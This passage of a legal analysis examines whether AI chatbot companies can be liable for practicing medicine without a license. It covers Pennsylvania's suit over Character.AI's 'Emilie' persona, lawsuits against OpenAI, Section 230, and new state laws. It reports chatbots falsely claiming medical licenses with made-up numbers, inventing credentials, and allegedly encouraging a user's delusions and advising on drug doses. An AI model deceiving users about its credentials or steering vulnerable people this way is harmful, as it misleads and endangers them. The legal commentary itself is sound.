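Other rulings have not settled the question. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google for defamation over false statements by its chatbots, including invented criminal convictions. *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) took no position on the novel issues because Google had assumed for its motion that AI output can be defamatory. Two days before the *Garcia* ruling, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in another defamation case. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) reports that the court relied on ChatGPT's warnings and OpenAI's efforts to reduce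 errors, which are ordinary defamation defenses.

On August 5, 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law that restricts algorithm-driven social media feeds for minors. The decision could be important for free-speech protection of algorithms, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*. The ruling is an imperfect precedent for AI assistants because a feed arranges other people's posts, while an assistant writes new sentences.

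The issue has also come up in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The widow of one victim alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI denies it could have known the gunman's plans. The widow has told the federal court that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

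### Trading software and property maps

Courts considered automated advice long before chatbots. In *Taucher v. Born* (1999), publishers sold books, newsletters and software about trading commodities. Federal law required them to register as commodity trading advisors, although they did not trade for customers or give them personal advice. A federal court in Washington, D.C., applied Justice White's personal nexus test and held that the requirement violated the publishers' First Amendment rights, including those of publishers who delivered their advice through software. The next year, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission exempted advisers who do not tailor their advice to particular clients.

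The Second Circuit reached a different result in *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000). The defendants sold Recurrence, a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. They advertised it as an automatic system and told customers to obey its signals without second-guessing them. The court held that the government could require registration. The signals were words, but the sellers meant them to cause trades "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient," with the customer merely relaying the program's instructions to the market.

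In *Vizaline v. Tracy* (2020), the Mississippi mapping case, the state's surveying board accused Vizaline of practicing without a state license. Vizaline used software to convert the descriptions of land in deeds into lines on satellite photographs, which it sold to small banks. The Fifth Circuit revived the company's First Amendment challenge and did not treat the use of software as a reason to reject the challenge. But it left the lower court to decide whether the state was regulating speech or conduct, so the case does not establish that software output is speech.

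*Taucher* and *Vartuli* are consistent if the important question is whether people weigh the advice or carry it out mechanically. Readers of a newsletter can compare its forecast with others and decide not to trade, but customers who used the Recurrence program as directed made no trading decisions of their own.

The Ninth Circuit drew a similar line in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). The case involved two people who, in 1988, relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants (Tone 2026, *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*). The court refused to treat the book's ideas as a product or make the publisher check their accuracy. But it distinguished aeronautical charts, which pilots use much as they use a compass, and suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might be like the charts. The case shows that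 a book's contents don't become a mechanical command just because readers rely on them heavily, even with terrible results.

Most health answers look more like the encyclopedia. The dizzy man can consider whether dehydration fits how he feels, ask a follow-up question or call a doctor. The woman with kidney disease can decide not to eat the lentils. This argument is stronger when the company's assistant gives reasons and names the facts that would change its answer, because both help the user judge the advice.

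The dose of warfarin is closer to *Vartuli*. If the assistant tells the man to take five milligrams tonight, he probably can't check the number and can only decide whether to take it. Still, the company has not told him to obey without thinking, as the sellers of Recurrence told their customers, and it may have told him to confirm the dose with his clinic. The clearest comparison would be software that sends a dose directly to an insulin pump, because the patient makes no decision about the dose. A prescription renewal like those in Utah is also more than advice, since a pharmacist treats it as permission to supply the drug.

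### Whether an assistant has a personal nexus with its user

*Vartuli* concerned how people use advice, while White's test asks whether the adviser has taken a particular client's affairs in hand.

The state can argue that an AI assistant tailors its advice to the individual more thoroughly than many human advisers do. It can ask a woman with kidney disease about her symptoms, read her blood tests and change her meal plan when she says she dislikes fish. The publishers of commodity trading advice in *Taucher v. Born* won because they knew nothing about their customers, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's later exemption would not have covered advice based on a client's circumstances.

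Financial regulators accept that software can give personal advice. In 2017, Securities and Exchange Commission staff said that robo-advisers, which recommend investments based on clients' answers to online questions, owe the same duties as other registered advisers. A health assistant that plans treatment from a questionnaire works in much the same way.

The company can reply that tailoring an answer does not create a professional relationship. No one at the company has met the woman, agreed to take her as a patient or promised to monitor her health. Its assistant answers anyone who types a question, and the company states in its terms that the assistant does not replace a doctor. Tone compares such advice to advice from a stranger, which an adult may accept or reject. He acknowledges that a long conversation with a chatbot differs from reading a book, but thinks general information from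 a chatbot should usually carry no legal duty of care.

White was also describing an adviser who claims to exercise judgment on a client's behalf. A general-purpose assistant that also writes poems and answers tax questions may answer a question about potassium without suggesting that the user has become anyone's client. If every tailored answer counted as practicing a profession, a search engine that adjusted its results to a user's age and location might need a license too.

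The comparison with a stranger works best for a single question and badly for a service that invites a user to connect her hospital records and gives her new advice after each blood test, because a stranger doesn't read someone's medical file. The stronger view is that a company can create the necessary relationship through the service it offers, even if no employee knows the user. A disclaimer should count for less when the rest of the product encourages reliance.

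Winning that argument would help a state, but it wouldn't decide the case. Even in the Second Circuit, where courts would probably apply intermediate scrutiny because of the relationship, the state would have to show that its license requirement protects patients.

### How Section 230 works

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, says that nobody may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider." If a man falsely writes on Facebook that his neighbor is a thief, the neighbor can sue him but not Meta. The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information, so a website that helps write the accusation can lose its protection. Section 230 also overrides conflicting state laws, so the defense could work against a medical board as well as a private plaintiff.

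To use Section 230 as a defense, an AI company would have to argue that somebody else provided the assistant's answer. It could point out that the model learned from other people's writing. That argument has some force when the assistant copies a paragraph from a leaflet written by a hospital, but much less when it combines the leaflet's advice with a user's blood tests to produce a menu that no one has written before.

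Few experts expect a Section 230 defense to succeed for newly written answers. Former Representative Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, thinks it does not protect AI companies for such answers, according to Brown in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. Volokh and Bambauer take the same view in *Can AI Libel You?* A researcher who worked on *Garcia* told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI did not raise the defense in that case. Quinn Emanuel's survey found that courts had decided most early chatbot cases without discussing Section 230.

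The most useful ruling so far came in *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, where investors alleged that fraudsters had used Meta's AI tools to write text and create images for ads promoting a worthless stock. Meta argued that the tools were neutral and that the fraudsters had supplied the offending content. On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg rejected the Section 230 defense at that stage. *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) quotes his distinction between a service that may "structure the information provided by users" and one that creates the information itself. Seeborg considered the ads' wording Meta's creation, even though the fraudsters' prompts had inspired it.

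The same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms*, in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread similar ads. The fraudsters had written those ads themselves, so Section 230 applied. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, says *Bouck* can be read to mean that Section 230 covers text an AI model repeats but not new text it produces. Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* in June because federal securities law barred the state claims, so an appeals court is unlikely to review his reasoning in that case.

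Munger, Tolles & Olson, which defended the AI company Character Technologies in *Garcia*, published a summary titled *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026). According to the summary, courts have become more reluctant to apply Section 230 early in a case when AI tools allegedly contributed to unlawful content.

### Characters that users write

Character.AI has a better Section 230 argument than the maker of a general-purpose assistant, because its users write the characters. Suppose a user names a character "Dr. Lee," describes him as a psychiatrist and writes his opening greeting. If the site merely displays those words to other people, the user has provided the information. A claim based on the false title would then resemble *Suddeth*.

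The conversation that follows is closer to *Bouck*. A stranger says she cannot sleep, and the model generates replies in which Dr. Lee says that he is licensed in Pennsylvania and that she has depression. The character's author may have inspired both statements but wrote neither. If the author had written the license claim into the greeting, the company could disclaim responsibility for that sentence, but not for the diagnosis.

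The user can also shape the answer. Reason reports that Goldman has suggested courts might treat a model and its user as co-creators, a status with no clear precedent. The law scholar Jess Miers thinks it would be hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately defeats reasonable safeguards. That would be a fair defense if someone spent an hour tricking an assistant into claiming a medical degree, but it would not cover the dizzy man, who asked a plain question and got the kind of answer the company built the assistant to give. Having a co-creator also does not protect the company under Section 230, because the law does not shield a company from liability for content it is partly responsible for creating.

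A company that loses a Section 230 argument may also have to wait longer to appeal. On August 10, 2026, in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026), the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's immediate appeal of rulings that denied it protection in suits over social media. According to Techdirt's *Section 230 stories*, the court treated the law as a defense against liability, not a right to avoid the lawsuit. In California and the other states of that circuit, a company may therefore have to hand over internal documents and go through a trial before an appeals court considers the defense.

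Section 230 stops a state from treating a company as the publisher of someone else's information. Even if a user had written every word, a medical board could also argue that it is enforcing a duty to hold a license. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit let Santa Monica penalize home-rental websites that took bookings for unregistered properties, because the rule concerned the bookings and did not require the sites to monitor their listings. The comparison is weaker for an assistant that only gives advice, because it handles no transaction apart from the words.

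## Enforcement by medical boards and lawsuits by users

Pennsylvania's medical board and several ChatGPT users are testing in court whether an AI company can practice medicine unlawfully. The board wants to stop chatbots from posing as doctors and does not have to show that the chatbots hurt anyone, while the users want damages from OpenAI and so have to prove that ChatGPT's advice injured them.

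### The chatbot that claimed to be a psychiatrist

On May 1, 2026, the Pennsylvania Department of State sued Character Technologies in the state's Commonwealth Court on behalf of the medical board (220 MD 2026). The case is based on one conversation. An investigator in Harrisburg opened a free Character.AI account with his state email address, searched for "psychiatry," and chose Emilie from the many characters that appeared. Her profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

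The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The chatbot brought up depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked if it could assess whether medication might help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed to have studied at Imperial College London, practiced for seven years and registered as a psychiatrist with Britain's medical regulator. He then asked about Pennsylvania, and the chatbot said it was licensed there too and gave a medical license number that the department says is invalid.

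Emilie, the character the investigator chose, was clearly not obscure. It had about 45,500 user interactions by April 17, though the complaint doesn't give the number of users, and a single user could account for many of those interactions.

In the complaint's single count, the department accuses the company of practicing medicine through its AI system. Most of the supporting detail concerns the title of psychiatrist and the false license number. The department does not allege that Emilie injured anyone or gave bad advice, and depression is a sensible thing to raise with someone who describes those symptoms. The state therefore avoids a dispute between expert witnesses over what a good psychiatrist would have said. The focus on false credentials also limits what a victory would establish, because a court could rule for the board without deciding whether an assistant that claims no credentials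 may diagnose a user.

The complaint asks the court to order the company to stop practicing medicine, and seeks no fine or damages. The Shapiro Administration announced that the state was also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continued. If the court repeated the complaint's wording, the company would have to work out what to change. It could block false license numbers fairly easily, but would have more trouble finding every doctor among the more than 18 million characters that users have created. The order might also require the company to stop its characters from assessing symptoms.

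Character Technologies' most natural defense is that its characters are fiction. The company labels its site with notices to treat the AI's replies as entertainment, and an actor who plays a surgeon on television does not practice medicine. But users can describe their symptoms to a character and get a reply about their own case, which television viewers cannot do. The company could also argue that the investigator knew he was talking to software. That would be a good defense against a fraud claim, which usually requires someone to have relied on the lie, but it is weaker here because the act forbids claiming authority to practice medicine whether or not anyone believes the claim.

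News reports through early December 2026 describe no ruling on the board's request.

### Bankruptcy and the sale of Character.AI

Character Technologies may be sold before the court decides Pennsylvania's suit. The company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12 to arrange a court-supervised sale. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), its announcement, cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds." A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) also cited the high cost of running the business. Pennsylvania was not asking for money, so its suit probably contributed little to the company's financial trouble.

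Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against the bankrupt company. Federal law makes an exception for governments enforcing their regulatory powers, although they generally can't collect money judgments while the bankruptcy lasts. Pennsylvania's board has a good argument that its case can continue, because it is asking only for an injunction. A user suing Character Technologies for damages would ordinarily have to wait and seek payment through the bankruptcy.

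On December 2, Character.ai named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC the winning bidder for its platform, at more than $32 million. Disney won a license to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the bankruptcy court scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8, and the company expected to complete them around the end of the month.

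The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as bankruptcy law allows, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Such a sale can protect the buyer from the old company's debts, but it does not permit the buyer to break state law. If Emilie still claims to have a Pennsylvania license under the new owner, the board can object to those new conversations. But it might have to file a second lawsuit, and the first would then have produced no ruling after eight months.

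Other states have also raised the false credentials in the bankruptcy. In November, 42 attorneys general opposed the auction, which included users' chat histories. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), they were concerned that users, including minors, had shared personal thoughts with chatbots posing as a "therapist" or "physician." People may tell a supposed doctor things they wouldn't type into a game, so a false title can also harm their privacy.

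### False licenses on other platforms

Chatbots on platforms other than Character.AI have also invented medical licenses. In June, *multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) described how the news organization Spotlight PA tested ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. A reporter chose a ready-made doctor character or wrote a description to create one, then listed symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Chatbots on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania license numbers. Under the same circumstances, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed.

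The evidence is stronger against some of these companies than others. Talkie's "Dr. Jenna" was a ready-made character with more than 37,000 "connectors." It suggested that the reporter might have depression, claimed five years of practice and gave its license number as 12345. Replika's chatbot at first said it couldn't give advice and recommended a health care provider. It invented a license number only after the reporter told the chatbot to consider itself a doctor. A user who gives a chatbot that role is unlikely to think it is licensed, so a board would have more trouble arguing that Replika misled the public.

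Kindroid told Spotlight PA that its model invents a license number to suit the role, as it would any other detail, and cannot check the medical board's registry. This explains the false number but is a poor defense, since a human impostor who makes up a number hasn't checked the registry either. Replika said it had "taken measures" to address valid concerns raised by Pennsylvania's lawsuit. The suit had influenced at least one other company before any ruling, though evidently not enough to prevent the false license number.

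Pennsylvania may bring more cases. Its Department of State has a 12-member task force on AI and unlicensed practice, and takes complaints about chatbots through an online form, a hotline and an email address.

Attorneys general elsewhere have relied more on consumer-protection law. In August 2025, Texas opened an investigation into Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio over chatbots that presented themselves as mental health professionals. In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders, mainly over the safety and privacy of children. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) reports an allegation that chatbots labeled "psychologists," "therapists" and "doctors" gave minors mental health advice. Kentucky is seeking $2,000 for each willful violation, while Pennsylvania has asked for no money. But consumer-protection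 cases usually depend on whether the company misled people, so its disclaimers matter more.

Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects others suing chatbot companies to use the lawsuit as a model.

### Four lawsuits against OpenAI

ChatGPT did not claim a license in Spotlight PA's test, so people suing OpenAI have to rely more on what it told them. Four lawsuits filed in 2026 accuse the company of practicing medicine without a license, among other claims. The plaintiffs' accounts are still allegations.

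The family of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old Californian, sued in May. Nelson died of an overdose in 2025 after asking ChatGPT about drugs for months. His family alleges that the chatbot advised him on doses and combinations.

Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, sued on July 1, represented by Tech Justice Law and another legal group. In the complaint, he says he first used ChatGPT for things like meal plans and weightlifting advice. By the fall of 2024, he was asking it about pain and had told it about his diagnosis and medication. In March 2025, he told it he believed he was Jesus and worried that he was delusional. ChatGPT allegedly said his experience might be a "divine calling." He survived a suicide attempt by overdose on March 28.

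Most of Lines's complaint concerns those religious conversations, but the licensing claim rests largely on advice about his nerve pain. He alleges that ChatGPT explained the pain, called it a "good sign" and advised him about the medicine he took for it. Elsewhere, he accuses OpenAI of diagnosing him and creating treatment plans for the pain and his bipolar disorder.

In the Winters lawsuit, filed in July, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT mixed inaccurate medical advice with spiritual guidance. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he says this led him to delay seeking care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung's arteries usually caused by a clot. His claim closely resembles the case of the dizzy man whose assistant tells him to rest and wait.

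David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington State, makes the claim most similar to the warfarin patient's. He alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him how much to take and reassured him when he went against his doctor. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reported in October that he was hospitalized with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting ChatGPT. Choosing a drug and a dose for someone comes close to the unlicensed prescribing that California's section 2052 forbids.

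### Negligence per se

Section 2052 does not expressly allow injured patients to sue, so Lines uses it to support a claim for negligence. Normally, he would have to show that OpenAI owed him a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused his injury. A jury would have to decide how a reasonable AI company behaves, with little precedent to guide it.

Negligence per se offers a shortcut by using a statute to define reasonable care. If a driver runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian doesn't need an expert to testify that careful drivers stop. California's version, in section 669 of its Evidence Code, creates a presumption of negligence if the plaintiff proves four things:

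- The defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation.
- The violation caused the death or injury.
- The injury resulted from the kind of event the law was meant to prevent.
- The injured person belonged to the group the law was meant to protect.

Lines argues that section 2052 exists to protect people seeking medical care against practitioners who lack the necessary training. If the court accepts all four elements, OpenAI would have to prove that it took due care. It could do so by showing that it acted as a reasonable company trying to obey the law would. But Lines could respond that such a company would have kept ChatGPT from giving this kind of advice, or brought in a licensed doctor.

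The presumption arises only if the court finds that OpenAI violated section 2052, so the unresolved questions about what counts as diagnosis apply here too. Lines also cites a newer California law that prohibits AI systems from implying they hold a health license. That law took effect in January 2026, nine months after his overdose, so he will have difficulty showing that OpenAI violated it when the company allegedly injured him.

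The licensing claim also fits awkwardly with the rest of his case. Lines alleges that ChatGPT is a defective product, which would let him recover damages without proving negligence. But practicing medicine is a service, and strict product liability generally doesn't cover professional services. Plaintiffs may plead inconsistent theories in the same complaint, but OpenAI can use each theory to attack the other.

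### Whether lack of a license proves lack of care

If a user sues OpenAI over medical advice, the company can argue that its lack of a medical license did not cause the harm. A license requirement specifies who may do something, unlike a rule about how to do it, such as stopping at red lights. For example, a careful driver with no license who hits a child who has run into the road has broken the law, but a license would not have prevented the accident.

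New York's highest court accepted this reasoning in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926). A chiropractor with no medical license treated a woman nine times, and she became paralyzed. The trial judge told the jurors that they could infer negligence from his lack of a license, and they awarded her $10,000. The high court overturned the verdict, holding that his breach of the licensing law mattered only if he had also treated her without the skill and care expected of a qualified practitioner. The state legislature later made unlicensed medical practice evidence of negligence when the treatment helped cause the injury.

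*Brown* doesn't bind a California court, but the causation requirement in section 669 allows the same argument. If the pastor's symptoms had been mild and misleading, and ChatGPT had told him what a careful doctor would have said, he would still have had the embolism, and it would be hard to blame it on the missing license. OpenAI would probably cite studies of its models' accuracy, although good average results would not show that the answer the pastor got was sound.

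The plaintiffs can make better use of the statute by arguing that if OpenAI took on a doctor's work, the court should judge its advice by a doctor's standard of care. *Brown* supports this argument. The pastor's lawyers could then call an emergency physician to testify that any competent doctor would have sent him to the hospital. They would have to prove that the advice was bad, as in an ordinary malpractice case, but OpenAI could no longer argue that the answer was good enough for a chatbot.

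### Causation and plaintiffs from other states

Even if the court accepts the presumption, Lines has to connect his injury to the unlicensed advice. That will be difficult if the advice concerned his nerve pain and the injury came from a suicide attempt during a manic episode. His allegation that ChatGPT made treatment plans for bipolar disorder gives him a closer connection. He could also argue that any competent clinician who knew about his diagnosis would have recognized the mania. The religious conversations may be the more likely cause, but they look less like the practice of medicine.

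The pastor has a simpler argument, because he says the advice made him delay treatment for a clot, which is dangerous to leave untreated. He would need to show when a doctor could have found the clot and that earlier treatment would have prevented the worst of the harm. OpenAI could point to other reasons for the delay, such as cost or his own reluctance.

Rosenthal has to prove that his use of ChatGPT caused his crisis, not just that it came first. He was already seeking help with his mental health, so OpenAI can argue that his condition would have worsened anyway. Prescription records, the doses he took and the timing of his symptoms would matter more than whether ChatGPT had a license.

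The pastor and Rosenthal also live outside California. Licensing law usually depends on where the patient is, so OpenAI could argue that section 2052 protects patients in California, not a man who received advice at home in Seattle. Rosenthal could reply that OpenAI is based in California and designed ChatGPT there. The choice of state could affect the result because a Washington statute treats most violations of safety laws as evidence that a jury may consider, without the presumption that applies in California.

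### Lost subscription fees

California's Unfair Competition Law gives plaintiffs a second way to sue. It forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and courts let plaintiffs prove that a practice is unlawful by showing that it violates another law. A customer can therefore base a claim on a violation of section 2052, even though he can't sue directly under that section.

Lines relies on licensing law less directly. He alleges that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful because it violated a criminal law against encouraging suicide, and unfair because it undermined medical licensing. He notes in his complaint that a licensed professional could face discipline for similar conduct, but he has to persuade the court that this makes a software company's practice unfair. If he claimed instead that the conduct was unlawful under licensing law, he could rely on the violation itself.

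The Unfair Competition Law does not provide damages for physical injury. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property, and can seek only a refund of what he paid or an injunction. Lines paid for ChatGPT Plus from at least May 2024 through June 2025, which comes to about $280 at $20 a month. A person who used the free version may have no claim under this law.

The injunction Lines seeks could matter much more than the refund. It would require OpenAI to end conversations automatically when users discuss suicide methods, display clear warnings about psychological dependency and submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor. If a court granted it, one customer would have obtained more detailed controls than Pennsylvania's board has requested. But the requests mostly concern suicide and dependency, so even a complete victory might not stop ChatGPT from answering ordinary medical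 questions.

### Whether OpenAI can blame the model

OpenAI could argue that it is not responsible for the advice because nobody at the company wrote or approved it. California restricted that argument with AB 316, a 2025 law that took effect in January 2026. When someone sues a company that developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm, the company may not defend itself by claiming that the AI "autonomously caused the harm."

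AB 316 leaves other defenses in place. OpenAI may still argue that the advice didn't cause the injury, that the company couldn't have foreseen the harm, or that the user or someone else was partly at fault. The law also doesn't make an AI company automatically liable for everything its model produces.

It also does not clearly settle whether OpenAI practiced medicine. The company could still argue that it only supplied a tool, which denies a violation without blaming the model. The difference between denying a violation this way and blaming the model is small, and a court might reject it if the argument amounted to saying that only ChatGPT had given the diagnosis.

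AB 316 covers civil suits over harm to a plaintiff, so it would not help a California board seeking an injunction without identifying an injured patient. OpenAI might object that Lines overdosed before the law took effect. Lines could answer that the law regulates which defenses a company may raise in court, and that he sued after it was in force.

### When disclaimers work

A disclaimer is most useful when a product implies a claim without stating it. A woman who connects her hospital records to an AI service with "Health" in its name might assume that a clinician reviews the answers. A clear notice beside each answer, explaining that software wrote it and no clinician checked it, would correct that impression. A board would then have trouble arguing that the company had presented its assistant as a doctor.

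A general disclaimer is much weaker when the chatbot makes a specific false claim. Emilie's statement about a Pennsylvania license answered a direct question and was more specific than a standing label saying that everything is fiction. Similarly, the Federal Trade Commission lets advertisers use fine print to qualify a claim but not to contradict it. The placement of a disclaimer also matters. According to White, several companion apps put their warnings in the terms of service that users accept at the start. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, doubted that users take in such disclaimers.

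Lines tries to stretch the idea of an implied claim, arguing that ChatGPT implied medical expertise simply by giving the kind of advice a doctor gives. If that were enough, every useful answer about a disease would count as a claim to be licensed, and laws against false credentials would become bans on giving advice. A court should require some further sign, such as a title, a claim of training or an offer to book an assessment.

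Disclaimers matter less when a company is accused of doing a doctor's work. Kindroid states in its terms that its products do not "constitute the practice of medicine," but a company can't decide that legal question for itself. A legislature can, however, give a disclaimer legal effect, as California does in its exemption for some alternative practitioners. Lines alleges that OpenAI cannot use that exemption because, among other reasons, it never disclosed that the model was unlicensed.

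OpenAI's usage policies of October 29, 2025, forbid using its services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice," without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Some people took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering health questions. OpenAI said that ChatGPT's behavior had not changed, and within three months it announced ChatGPT Health.

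The policy best fits a business that builds a service on OpenAI's models, such as a clinic that wants to send patients automated treatment plans. It is harder to apply to the dizzy man, who asks about his own symptoms and isn't advising anyone. OpenAI could cite the policy to show that it never meant ChatGPT to replace a doctor, but the man's lawyer could use it as evidence that OpenAI knew some tailored medical advice requires a license. If ChatGPT routinely gives such advice anyway, the lawyer has the better argument.

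In a negligence case, a warning can still reduce what a company owes. If ChatGPT told the pastor to go to the hospital and he stayed home, a jury could assign him much of the blame. A small notice that ChatGPT makes mistakes would count for less if the answer above it told him he didn't need a doctor.

California law restricts terms that limit a company's liability. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the state's Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that a hospital had required a patient to sign before treating him. An AI company could argue that its service is less essential than a hospital's. But section 1668 of California's Civil Code also voids contracts that excuse a company from responsibility for its own violation of the law, even a negligent one. In 2006, a state appeals court applied that section and held that a gym's release did not block a member's claim that unsafe pool conditions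 had violated health laws. A user who proves that OpenAI practiced medicine without a license could therefore also use the violation to challenge the company's liability limits.

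## State laws written for health chatbots

Pennsylvania's medical board is suing over Emilie, a chatbot that claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist, under an act written for human practitioners. Since 2025, other states have passed laws that explicitly mention AI. The Petrie-Flom Center essay divides them into laws on what a chatbot may claim to be and laws on what it may do. The laws on what a chatbot may claim to be now cover most health professions in California, but nearly all the limits on what a chatbot may do concern mental health.

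### False titles and claims

California already made it a crime for unlicensed people to imply, with words such as "doctor," that they hold a health license. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), in force since January 2026, lets licensing boards enforce those rules against anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system that uses the forbidden words in its advertising or functionality. A separate clause prohibits wording that implies a licensed human is giving the advice. A company would violate that clause if its chatbot signed replies "Maria Lopez, RN" and no nurse had written them.

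AB 489 applies only to a "term, letter, or phrase," so a company could argue that it may show a cartoon doctor in a white coat if no words suggest a license. The law covers every profession in the part of the state's code on healing arts, including medicine, pharmacy and nursing. It also covers registered dietitians, but California has no dietetics board, so it is unclear which agency would act against a chatbot that claimed that title.

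Under AB 489, each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, so a company whose chatbot called itself a doctor in 1,000 conversations would commit at least 1,000 violations. The law doesn't set its own fine, so the penalty depends on the title rule the company broke. A board can also seek an injunction.

The state medical association and SEIU California, a labor union, sponsored the bill, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025). The board supported the bill and planned to help set up an enforcement code for it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in *Health care professions* (2025) that the bill "clarifies" that existing title rules apply to AI companies. A board could cite that word to argue that the old rules already covered chatbots, but a committee's opinion in 2025 is weak evidence of what earlier legislators meant.

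The Florida pastor who blames ChatGPT for his delayed treatment includes a claim under California's AB 489, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* (2026). Like Michael Lines, he was injured before the law took effect, and it assigns enforcement to the licensing boards without mentioning private lawsuits, so his claim of unlicensed practice would have a better chance.

Oregon and Tennessee have narrower rules. Oregon reserves the title of nurse for humans. Tennessee's law, according to LexBlog (2026), forbids anyone who develops or deploys AI from presenting it to the public as a "qualified mental health professional" or as able to do that professional's work. It applies even to a company that openly says its therapist is software. Users can sue under the law, and the penalty is $5,000 per violation, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026),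 a survey published by an app company.

A wider rule takes effect in Colorado on January 1, 2027. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), a company may not state that a chatbot's output comes from certain licensed professionals, is endorsed by them or is equivalent to their services. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists health care providers and dietitians among these professions. An assistant could still plan meals for the woman with kidney disease, but its maker could not advertise the plan as equal to a dietitian's.

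### The Illinois ban on AI therapy

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, regulates more than claims. No "individual, corporation, or entity" may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Because the act names corporations, Illinois doesn't have to argue about whether a company counts as a "person," as a medical board might have to.

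The act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioral health. The word "improve" makes this definition very broad. An app that suggests a walk whenever its user feels low is meant to improve her mental health, even though it doesn't diagnose or treat anything.

The Illinois act's list of licensed professionals includes psychologists, social workers, counselors and psychiatric nurses, but its last entry excludes physicians. Read literally, the act would stop psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy. Legislators more likely meant the medical practice act to regulate physicians instead. If so, the act limits how psychologists use AI but not how psychiatrists use it.

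A therapist may let AI schedule appointments, handle bills, keep her notes and find referrals, but she remains responsible for everything it produces. If she records or transcribes a session and uses AI to help with that work, she needs the client's written consent. Accepting an app's general terms of use doesn't count as consent.

Licensed therapists in Illinois may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. They may use AI to draft a treatment plan if they review and approve the draft. They may not use it to "detect emotions or mental states," even with their review, so they could not use software that monitors sessions for signs of suicidal distress as a check on their own judgment.

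The act exempts religious counseling, peer support by people who have had similar problems, and public self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy." The maker of a general-purpose assistant would probably rely on the self-help exemption. The word "materials" fits a workbook better than a conversation in which an assistant asks a man why he can't sleep and plans a week of exercises for his anxiety. But the exemption depends on what a product purports to offer, so a company that doesn't claim to offer therapy has a reasonable case.

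After a hearing, the state's professional regulation department can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation, with the amount depending partly on how much harm they caused. The act does not mention private lawsuits.

### Nevada's "specifically programmed" test

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), which took effect in July 2025, regulates claims and conduct. It applies to anyone who operates or provides an AI system. A provider may not state or imply that its system can give professional mental health care, or that the system is a therapist, a psychiatrist or a doctor. When only the chatbot makes such a claim, the provider is not liable unless it "knowingly" caused or programmed the chatbot to make it. A platform that hosts user-made characters could therefore argue that it didn't know about a character's claim until someone complained.

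AB 406 also forbids providers from offering a system "specifically programmed" to give a service that would be professional mental health care if a human gave it. The comparison with a human avoids the argument that software cannot practice a profession. But a general-purpose model is hard to describe as specifically programmed for therapy, unless its maker gives it instructions to run counseling sessions.

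This test could work against safety. A company that builds a therapy app with psychologists' help is more likely to violate the law than one whose general-purpose assistant answers the same distressed user with less preparation.

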